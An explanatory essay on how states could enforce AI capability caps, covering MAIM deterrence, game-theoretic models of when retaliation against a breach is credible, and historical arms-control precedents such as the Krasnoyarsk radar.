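# Credible retaliation against breaches of AI capability caps

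## Capability caps, breaches and the responses open to a rival

A capability cap is a limit on how capable an AI system may be, or on the computing power and research methods used to build one. States might set a cap by treaty or observe one informally, each holding back as long as the others do. A breach is any act that exceeds the cap, whether openly or in secret. The other states must then decide how to respond. Their likely response matters even before a breach, because a government tempted to break the cap will try to predict it.

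These questions belong to deterrence theory, which studies how one party discourages another from an act by threatening consequences. Cold War strategists developed much of the theory around nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a prominent attempt to apply it to AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state's bid for AI dominance will lead its rivals to disable the project, a condition they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A month later, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned against building AI smarter than humans, assessed the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence and found that it fell short.

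### What a cap could limit

The simplest cap to write down is a ceiling on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If the ceiling were 10^26 operations, a data center with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds, how fast they run and for how long can therefore estimate whether a breach is possible there. But compute is only a stand-in for capability. Better training methods produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, and MIRI points out that developers can extend a model's abilities considerably after the main training run, through further tuning and software that lets the model act as an agent.

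A cap could instead name the capabilities it forbids. It could use the list in the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy*: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. This comes closer to what governments fear, but it is hard to comply with. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and training a model to excel at programming will probably make it better at AI research too. A laboratory could therefore breach the cap by accident and find out only from its own tests, and a foreign government would find out even later, if at all.

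The remaining option is to ban a method. The usual candidate is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI each do world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Hendrycks has since offered the recursion as an example of a red line, an announced or understood point at which a response will follow. He expects that a recursion would take months and that rivals could notice it. MIRI is doubtful, partly because AI already helps researchers and will help them a little more with each model. This makes salami slicing possible, where a developer advances toward the line in steps too small to justify a response individually.

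MIRI would rather set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in data centers, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. That seems right if we consider only ease of monitoring. A compute ceiling is cruder than a ban on recursion, but a rival is more likely to detect a breach of it.

### Why the parties have to enforce it themselves

A national regulator can fine a company or shut it down, but no institution has comparable power over the United States or China. Each holds a veto in the United Nations Security Council, so the Council cannot authorize action against either. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise start from the premise that states in a system with no central authority rely on their own strength for security.

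They argue that voluntary moratoriums would fail. Armed forces want exactly the hazardous capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. As a general rule, this is too strong. States keep many agreements that nobody would fight over, because breaking them would do the states more harm than good. Force is one way to make a breach unattractive, but it is unclear whether anything milder could do the same for AI.

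An agreement is self-enforcing when keeping it serves each party's own interest better than breaking it, given how the others will react. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 3 units a year to each state, an open race is worth 1, and an unanswered breach is worth 5 to the state that commits it. A state that breaks the cap and sets off a race after one year gains 2 units in that year and loses 2 in every year that follows. By the end of the third year, it is worse off than if it had kept to the cap.

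The prospect of years of losses can't deter a breach that produces a lead no later response can undo, because those losses would never arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion might produce such a lead, with the advantage of moving first lasting for years or indefinitely. A cap on AI therefore depends more on fast detection and response than a tariff agreement does, since the party injured by a tariff breach can take its time. The threat to respond is also less credible if responding would hurt the injured party more than living with the breach, because the rival can work that out.

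### The responses, from mildest to most severe

A response is anything a rival does because of a breach, including retaliation after the fact and disruption of a project still under way.

The mildest response is a matching breakout, in which the rival also abandons the cap and resumes development. The rival can do this without attacking anyone or getting permission, but it ends the cap.

The next option is sanctions and export cutoffs, above all of the advanced chips that large AI projects run on. The United States already restricts chip exports, with no cap in force. On November 16, 2026, its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain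 chip row* reported. If Washington had been answering a breach, that would count as counter-retaliation, the breaching state's reply to the response. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip that Chinese buyers can obtain under license, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The existing restrictions also pose a difficulty for a future cap, because Washington cannot threaten to cut off chips that it already withholds.

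Sabotage goes further by interfering with the rival's project itself, through insiders or cyberattacks. The attacker may hope to keep its role secret. Kinetic attack is at the top of the list, and means using physical weapons such as missiles, drones or bombs against data centers. The order is rough, because a cyberattack that spread into a country's power grid could do more harm than a missile that hit a single building. In general, though, responses higher on the list are harder to deny and carry a higher risk of war.

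These responses can discourage a breach through denial or punishment. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. MIRI's example is supplying weapons to an ally, which makes an invasion less attractive by improving the ally's chances of resisting it. Deterrence by punishment threatens costs beyond the failure of the act, such as economic sanctions in reply to military aggression, so that even a successful aggressor ends up worse off. Sabotage of a training run is denial, while a general trade embargo is punishment. A chip cutoff combines the two, since it deprives the project of hardware and also hurts the wider economy. A matching breakout is harder to classify because it denies the breaching state its lead if the rival can catch up, but does little otherwise.

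MIRI, drawing on Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, notes that strategists often regard denial as more stable than punishment and less likely to lead to escalation. But denial may not deter a determined state unless it makes failure almost certain.

A threat of either kind works only if the other side believes it. The state making the threat needs the means, or technical ability, to carry it out, and the will to do so despite the consequences for itself. Means and will are two of the seven conditions for successful deterrence on MIRI's list. With AI, a threat tends to be stronger on one than the other. The United States or China could certainly hit a data center with a missile, although MIRI doubts that strikes would reach enough of a widely spread project. It is more doubtful that a leader would order such a strike against a nuclear-armed rival. Covert sabotage requires less will,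 but the means are in doubt because a developer can repair the damage and start again.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side dared launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate in kind. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's chief AI officer) claim that AI is bringing about a similar standoff. They argue that a state racing toward superintelligence, their word for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it may let the state dictate terms to everyone else. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes, and the three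 think that sabotage is relatively easy.

The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place, so the cases show that the temptation to attack a rival preventively is real but that governments can resist it.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, when it is too late to save anyone. What Hendrycks and colleagues call a maiming attack disables a rival's AI project and is meant to prevent the harm before it happens. MAIM is therefore mainly deterrence by denial.

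The possible actions form an escalation ladder, a series of steps of increasing severity. Espionage comes first, since a state has to know what its rival is building before it can decide to interfere. Next come covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, kinetic attacks and finally broader hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI, which are punishment rather than denial. According to MIRI, the ladder gives the other side chances to back down and lets a state that is unsure whether the milder measures work try them first.

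Deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not require a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between the leading AI powers, and it recommends measures to steady the standoff: states should communicate their escalation ladders clearly, place AI infrastructure far from population centers and allow some transparency into data centers. Critics, including MIRI, dispute whether such a standoff would be stable.

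Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had earlier expressed the same readiness to use force, but to enforce a treaty. In TIME magazine in 2023, he called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated it, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." In his proposal, a coalition enforces a rule on an outsider, whereas in MAIM the United States and China restrain each other.

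The most obvious thing an agreed cap would add to MAIM is a defined violation. *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to "destabilizing AI projects" without saying exactly which projects those are, so a government could attack one that its owner sincerely thought harmless, or leave a harmful one alone. Under a cap, both sides would at least be arguing about whether a project had exceeded the same agreed limit.

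A cap could also help states obtain inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the threat of maiming to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, since a state needs inspections to know when the threat applies. If the parties negotiated inspections along with the cap, they would have them before any party made a threat.

A cap also gives a state a justification for retaliating. If it sabotages a foreign data center after a breach, it can tell its own public and third countries that it is responding to a broken promise, whereas without a cap it would be the aggressor. This should make its willingness to respond somewhat more credible, but it doesn't add to its means of responding, and a rival can use a precise cap to judge how close it can safely come to a breach.

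### Where the United States and China stand in December 2026

The two governments have announced no binding cap on AI. A tacit one looks unlikely too, since both are openly competing for the lead.

The United States and China had held their first AI dialogue by September 24, 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After that week's summit in Washington, the White House announced a standing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits," a further exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China's State Council confirmed this in nearly the same words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both versions.

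Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to carry notices of accidents and did not expect the talks to reach comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent still listed a direct channel among the aims of the talks in November, ahead of a summit in Shenzhen. This suggests that the channel was not yet working.

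In Shenzhen on November 19, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent disclosed the agreement on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. Even a binding version would not be a capability cap, because it would restrict what armed forces may leave to AI without limiting how capable the AI may become.

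Trump came closer to the subject the next day, when he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or timetable. That same week, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of dialogue due in November.

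Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Britain takes over the group's presidency there, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes its members will agree to an AI safety "pact" by November 2027. Few people know what form the pact would take, and it would need approval from both Washington and Beijing, according to a Politico analysis summarized in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

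## When a threat to answer a breach is believed

A government tempted to break a capability cap can learn little from its rivals' warnings, because a state that would not respond has good reason to issue the same warnings as one that would. It can learn more by asking whether responding would serve its rivals' own interests after a breach. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on other people's decisions, offers a systematic way to examine this question.

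### A game with two moves

Suppose two states have agreed on a cap. One of them, the potential breacher, first chooses whether to keep or break it. If it breaks the cap and the other state, the responder, finds out in time, the responder chooses whether to respond or acquiesce (let the breach stand).

The breacher can predict the response by reasoning backward, starting with what the responder would prefer once the breach has happened. If the responder would then rather acquiesce, the breacher can ignore any earlier threat. Without this test, any threat would work if it were severe enough. Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame-perfect when it passes the test at every point in the game. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) describes a threat as credible in this sense if no player would want to back out unilaterally when the time came to carry it out.

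American policy in the 1950s shows why dire threats can fail to be believed. In 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling was among those who doubted this. If the Soviet Union seized some allied territory, an American president would have to choose between national suicide and giving up the territory, and Soviet leaders might well expect him to give it up.

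### What a breach is worth

Let complying with the cap be worth zero, so that a breach is tempting whenever it is worth more than zero. Its worth to the breacher is

(1 − d·r·s)·G − d·r·L − K

where

- G is the gain from a breach that succeeds,
- d is the chance that the responder detects the breach in time to act,
- r is the chance, as the breacher sees it, that the responder then responds,
- s is the chance that the response stops the project,
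- L is any loss that the response inflicts beyond stopping the project, and
- K is the cost of the project.

The project fails only if the responder detects it, responds and succeeds, which happens with probability d·r·s. Otherwise, the breacher gains G. It suffers L whenever the responder responds, even if the project survives, and it incurs K in every case.

The numbers here and below are illustrative. Let G = 100, K = 10, d = 0.8, r = 0.5 and s = 0.6, with no added punishment (L = 0). The project then fails 24% of the time, and the breach is worth 76 − 10 = 66. The breacher has a 40% chance of facing a response, so L must exceed 66 ÷ 0.4 = 165 to deter it, far more than the breacher hoped to gain. If the breacher fully believed the threat (r = 1), the breach would be worth 42 and L would only have to exceed 42 ÷ 0.8 = 52.5, so doubling r cuts the required punishment by more than two thirds.

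### When responding pays

A responder that acquiesces suffers the full harm of the breach, H. If it responds, it still suffers H with probability 1 − s, because the response may fail. It also pays the direct cost of the response, C, and accepts a chance e of a war that would cost it W. Responding is therefore the better choice only if

s·H > C + e·W

Let H = 100, C = 5 and W = 1,000. With s = 0.6, the response prevents 60 units of harm on average, and subtracting the direct cost leaves 55. Responding is worthwhile only if the risk of war is below 55/1,000, or 5.5%. If s rises to 0.9, that threshold rises to 8.5%.

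The value of r comes from this second condition. If the breacher knew all of the responder's numbers, it would know whether a response was coming, and r would be either 1 or 0, but usually it has to guess. Suppose it thinks the responder is equally likely to put the risk of war at 3% or at 8%. With s = 0.6, the responder would act at 3% and acquiesce at 8%, so the breacher should set r at 0.5.

Here are the results for two values of r and s, keeping d = 0.8:

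| Chance that a response stops the project (s) | Risk of war below which responding pays | Believed chance of a response (r) | Worth of a breach without added punishment | Punishment (L) needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.5% | 0.5 | 66 | over 165 |
| 0.6 | 5.5% | 1 | 42 | over 52.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.5% | 0.5 | 54 | over 135 |
| 0.9 | 8.5% | 1 | 18 | over 22.5 |

A more effective response makes the project more likely to fail. It also gives the responder a better reason to act, which should raise r as well.

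Nobody knows the real values, and people disagree most about H. Advocates of MAIM take H to be enormous. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford reconstructs their case as including the premise that China would rather risk war than be dominated. If the responder thinks domination is as bad as war, so that H is also 1,000, responding is worthwhile in the example up to a war risk of 59.5%. But the responder has to see the danger first. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a study from the AI policy think tank IAPS, Oscar Delaney estimated a chance of about 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. He thought Chinese officials might find such futuristic scenarios hard to take seriously.

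Others think the harm would be smaller or slower to arrive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one state absolute dominance. The political scientist James Fearon, in an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival. If they are right, H might be closer to 40 than to 1,000, while a nuclear war would be just as harmful, so the responder should accept a war risk of no more than 1.9%.

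The breacher can also influence the responder's calculation. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organization, discusses how a state could avert attacks on its AI projects. It could harden, hide or duplicate its facilities, which lowers s, or threaten to retaliate, which raises the expected cost of responding. It could also offer transparency or shared technology to make attacking less attractive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI sector more resilient to deter conflict and protect American progress from disruption. Under a cap, a state that hardened its facilities, even for honest reasons, would also make its own promise harder to enforce. If hardening brought s down to 0.2, for example, the highest acceptable risk of war would fall to 1.5%.

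### Why the threat of failure may not deter

If the responder threatens only to stop the project, L is zero, and a breach stops being worthwhile only when d·r·s exceeds 1 − K/G, which is 90% in the example. If detection, willingness and success were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 97%. The threshold is this high because a breacher that fails is only 10 units worse off than if it had complied.

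Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND make this objection to MAIM. They argue that a state that halts its AI program bears "essentially the same costs" as one whose program a rival has sabotaged, because both lose the program. A state that expects to lose it either way may as well try. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion from the size of the prize. It thinks the delay caused by sabotage is too small to deter a state that sees world dominance or its own survival at stake. If G rose from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changed, deterring even a breacher certain of a response would take a punishment above 637.5.

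Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote the RAND objection and reply that threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats tied to the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, would push the state toward safer ones. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Its rivals would also have good evidence of its intentions if it refused all inspection and negotiation while they escalated. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state expecting this treatment would race at all costs.

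This is a reasonable defense of making threats, but much of it concerns how to manage a race that deterrence has failed to prevent. Spending on protection also has opposing effects, since it raises K while lowering s.

A better answer, at least for a cap, is that a state loses less by complying than by being sabotaged. If it complies, it keeps its data centers and can still use them for everything below the limit. An attack that destroyed them would end those permitted uses too, and that loss would count toward L. The RAND objection is strongest against a ban on nearly all advanced AI, or against a response precise enough to ruin only the forbidden project, and weaker against a high cap enforced by blunter means.

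The formula may also overstate the temptation, because it values a gamble at its average result. MIRI notes that governments are often more cautious than that, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment or setting off an escalation could deter leaders even when the average favors a breach. But if a government suspects that its rival is already cheating, a breach looks better by comparison, because complying is now worth less than zero to a government that may end up dominated anyway.

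When denial is weak, adding punishment raises its own credibility problem. If the response is a penalty that cannot stop the project, s is zero, and so is the left side of the responder's condition. Once the breach has happened, the responder therefore does better by not responding. A breacher who reasons backward from this will not believe a threat of pure punishment in this simple game, however much the punishment would hurt. For the threat to be believable, the responder's decision must also depend on something outside the game.

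### Tying hands and sinking costs

Schelling's solution was for the state to give up some of its freedom to back down. He wrote that for a threat to be as credible as possible, its maker should "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying it out. The extreme case is the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, a 1964 film Schelling advised on. The machine would destroy humanity automatically if an enemy attacked. Reiter lists milder methods from Schelling's work and later literature. For example, a state can stake its reputation on defending an ally by signing an alliance treaty. It can station a few troops where an invader would have to kill them, so that its public would demand war. It can also create a risk of war that it does not fully control.

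*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a threat believable. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty they suffer only if they fail to follow through. Fearon's main example is audience costs, the political penalty that the domestic public imposes on a leader who backs down. Leaders sink costs by spending money up front that they can't recover whatever happens later, for example on mobilizing troops.

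In the game above, tying hands changes the responder's decision. If backing down would leave its leader a further 20 units worse off, the condition for responding becomes s·H + 20 > C + e·W. With s = 0.6, the highest risk of war the responder would accept rises from 5.5% to 7.5%. Even a pure punishment becomes worth carrying out if the risk of war is below 1.5%.

A sunk cost does not enter the condition, because the responder has paid it either way. It makes a threat more believable by showing what kind of state the responder is. Suppose the breacher can't tell whether a breach would do its rival 100 units of harm or only 20, and would hold back if it were sure of a response. If s is 0.6 and the risk of war is 3%, the rival would respond at 100 and acquiesce at 20. A rival that stood to lose only 20 would never spend more than 20 to appear resolute. A rival facing the greater harm would spend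 up to 75, because it would lose that much on average from a breach and its own response. Spending 40 would therefore prove that the rival faced the greater harm and would respond.

Fearon modeled each kind of signal as a game and found that leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either one. Leaders did better on average by tying hands, even though this created a greater risk of war than sinking costs did. He acknowledged that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to operate in every real case. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) offers a possible reason. Mobilizing an army costs money up front but also improves the odds of winning, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once. Bluffing is possible in his model, which includes both effects. Preparing to disable a rival's AI projects would likewise be expensive and raise s, so a potential breacher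 should take it as evidence of resolve but not as proof.

There is some evidence that politicians read such signals roughly as the theory predicts. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both kinds of signal affected how resolved the members judged a state to be, and the public reacted to them too. A survey experiment can show how people interpret a hypothetical crisis, but not what they would do in a real one.

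Reiter argues that states rarely tie their hands, because leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war and will accept a less believable threat to keep a way out. He finds that every alliance since 1945 contains flexible language that lets members stay out of a war without violating the treaty. NATO's founding treaty, for instance, commits each member to "such action as it deems necessary." He also argues that the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which many describe as a real doomsday machine, never gave computers the power to start a nuclear war. He allows for exceptions, but expects states to prefer sinking costs, since this makes a threat more believable while leaving them free to decide whether to carry it out.

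Fearon's result and Reiter's claim could both be right, because Fearon's is about what would serve leaders best in a model and Reiter's is about what leaders have done. Reiter's evidence seems the better guide to how states would write a cap. A cap that obliged its members to attack a violator would be unlike any alliance he examined. A clause allowing each member to take whatever measures it considers appropriate is much more likely, and it would leave r well below 1.

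Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness is an advantage. They point out that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly where the line is, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The example also concerns an act that everyone would recognize as an attack, whereas training an AI model looks like ordinary business until someone establishes that it broke the cap.

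Audience costs also add more credibility to threats of visible responses than to threats of secret ones. A president who publicly promises sanctions will face awkward questions if none follow. If the promised response is secret sabotage, voters can't tell whether the president carried it out, so they can hardly punish the president for failing to.

### Whether past behavior matters

A state might also carry out a threat to protect its reputation, even when doing so harms its own interests. If it doesn't respond to one breach, other states may conclude that it won't respond to the next. This belief has a long history in American foreign policy. Reiter gives a recent example, the Republican argument that the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan damaged America's reputation and led directly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

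The political scientist Daryl Press challenged the idea in his 2005 book *Calculating Credibility*. He argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether that side kept its word in the past. One of his cases is Berlin, where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines between 1958 and 1961 and let them pass. Press found that American and British officials kept taking his threats seriously because Soviet military power was growing, whereas the reputation theory predicts that the threats would have lost their force.

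Defenders of reputation reply that studying crises may miss most of its effect, because a state with a firm reputation may face few challenges to begin with. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo compared states' records across many disputes and found that those that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges. This correlation could have other causes, such as weakness, which can lead a state to back down and also invite challenges. But the finding is compatible with the evidence from crises, since an opponent's past behavior could influence whether a state starts a confrontation, while power and interests dominate its thinking once one is under way.

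Whether reputation counts matters most for small breaches. If a laboratory exceeds a compute ceiling by 5%, the harm is slight, and responding to that breach alone would rarely be worth a risk of war. If reputation counts, a response may still be worthwhile as a warning against larger breaches, and a potential breacher would have to expect a response. If Press is right, rivals would ignore any reputation the responder gained, and the responder would do better to put its effort into detecting breaches and stopping the dangerous ones. There is no record yet of anyone enforcing an AI cap, so states would have to judge the first threats mostly by power and interests in either case.

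### The temptation to forgive

Even a threat that passes the test of backward reasoning can fail if the two sides can talk after the breach. Farrell and Maskin showed this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. In their version, each gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets −1.

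The players could agree that after any cheating, both will cheat forever. This threat is subgame-perfect, since once the punishment has begun, neither player would stop cheating alone, as cooperating against a cheater yields −1. But both would gain by stopping together. The injured player loses 2 in every round of punishment, so the offender can suggest that they overlook the incident and return to cooperation. An offender who expects this has little reason to fear the threat. The same objection applies to a threat to return to racing after a breach of a cap.

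In the earlier example, forgiveness means that the breacher stops when caught and escapes any added punishment. A breach is still worth trying, even though no detected project is ever finished. With d at 0.8, the breacher has a 20% chance of collecting 100 undetected, for a project that costs 10, so the breach has an expected value of 20 − 10 = 10.

Farrell and Maskin's solution is a punishment that the injured player would rather carry out than forgo. In their game, the offender cooperates for a while as the injured player cheats, and then both return to cooperation. Suppose this lasts one round. The injured player gets 3 in that round but would get only 2 by forgiving at once, so it has no reason to accept a plea for leniency. The offender gains 1 by cheating and then loses 3 in the round of penance. If the offender refuses to do penance, the penance starts again in the next round, which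 leaves the offender worse off if it cares enough about the future. In this case, players need only value the next round at more than a third of the current one.

Farrell and Maskin call an arrangement weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where both would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found an error in the general proof of when such arrangements exist and repaired it by making the conditions slightly more demanding. The one-round penance above does not depend on that proof, since anyone can check it by hand.

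For a cap, this favors penalties that transfer something to the injured state over penalties that hurt both sides. The breacher might have to hold back some AI work that the cap permits while its rival continues, or give up part of its chip supply. The penalty need not be large. In the example with forgiveness, a transfer worth more than 12.5 would remove the remaining temptation to breach, because the breacher would lose that amount in the 80% of cases where the responder catches the breach.

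However, the breacher has to cooperate in its own punishment, and it will do so only while it has more to gain from restoring the cap than from continuing to break it. A government that had trained one oversized model might accept such a penalty, but one that believed it was months away from a permanent lead would probably refuse.

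## Recognizing a breach in time to respond

So far, a single number, d, has stood for the chance that the responder detects a breach in time to act. For that to happen, an intelligence service has to notice the project, its government has to become sure enough of the facts and settle on a response, and the response has to take effect before the violator benefits from the breach.

### What follows detection

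In early 1961, the debate over a proposed ban on nuclear tests was about how to detect violations. That January, Fred Iklé's *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" argued that even near-certain detection would not deter a state that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had already made this case at RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960).

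*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarizes Iklé's reasons for expecting a weak reaction to a violation. The injured government might value its long-term policies more than punishing one violation. World opinion would be little help, because people forget quickly. Sanctions would be hard to keep up and would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. The injured state could restore the military position it would have had without the agreement, but a cheater that expects only this gains if nobody catches it and is no worse off than before if somebody does. Iklé described this outlook as "heads you lose, tails we're even." He wanted states to show in advance that they would go further, by spending more on defense and accepting a more intense arms race, but he doubted that they would.

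A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, confirmed much of his pessimism. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could direct a nationwide missile defense. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. An American satellite spotted it in July 1983, when it was already ten stories high and had been under construction for several years. Cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

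The press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* noted that the Reagan administration considered the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and a definite one by February 1985. Moscow insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space. But the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that it contradicted the treaty in a private note from December 1986, which George Washington University has since made public.

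By July 1988, President Reagan's advisers all agreed that the radar was a serious violation, but the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show them arguing over whether to declare it a "material breach," the legal term for a violation grave enough to justify suspending a treaty. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that if Reagan wouldn't do it, no future president would. The State Department replied that the Soviets had stopped construction, so diplomatic pressure seemed to be working. It also feared that a declaration would signal an American withdrawal from the treaty, and the Soviets were better placed to build missile defenses if the treaty ended. For the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Robert Herres argued that there could be no material breach until the radar was transmitting, since nobody would know its characteristics before then. The CIA's director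 thought the radar probably filled a gap in Soviet early warning, and reported that intelligence agencies disagreed about whether it could also direct a missile defense.

The advisers also had few options left. Few of them wanted to leave the treaty, as Washington later did with the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles over Russian violations. Five years after the discovery, *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard* advised against a declaration, partly because everyone would ask what the United States planned to do next and "all recognize that we currently have no response." Reagan put off the declaration and, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), ordered the Pentagon to develop "appropriate and proportionate responses." *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that the study was due a week before the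 presidential election, which made a major decision before the vote unlikely.

Washington's one effective source of pressure was its refusal to conclude new strategic arms treaties until the Soviets had dealt with the radar. In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" and that dismantling it would open the way to a strategic arms agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), he also implied that the Soviet military had misled civilian leaders about the radar. A government accused of breaking an AI cap might likewise have to find out what its own laboratories had been doing.

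Enforcement in the Krasnoyarsk case was therefore slow but eventually succeeded. The Americans could wait because in 1988 the radar was still three to four years from operating, and because one radar would not have given the Soviets a missile defense. Neither condition would necessarily hold for an AI project.

The United States also needed less outside help than it would for something like an international chip embargo. When a response depends on allies, the evidence has to convince them too. Roberts writes that by 2001 many allies distrusted American evidence of violations. The Reagan administration had failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration had bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan without convincing its critics that the plant had anything to do with weapons.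 Roberts adds that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in the punishment.

### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might use their visits to spy. Suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors in a year and one comes from a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have a 15% chance of finding the test and seven have a 35% chance.

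No seismologist could say which of those numbers was enough. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides never agreed on one, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Daley applies the lesson to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. The joint body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The parties would settle beforehand what counted as a significant breach and what would follow. This would restrict them less than a capability cap, because either side could still train whatever it liked as long as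 it gave notice.

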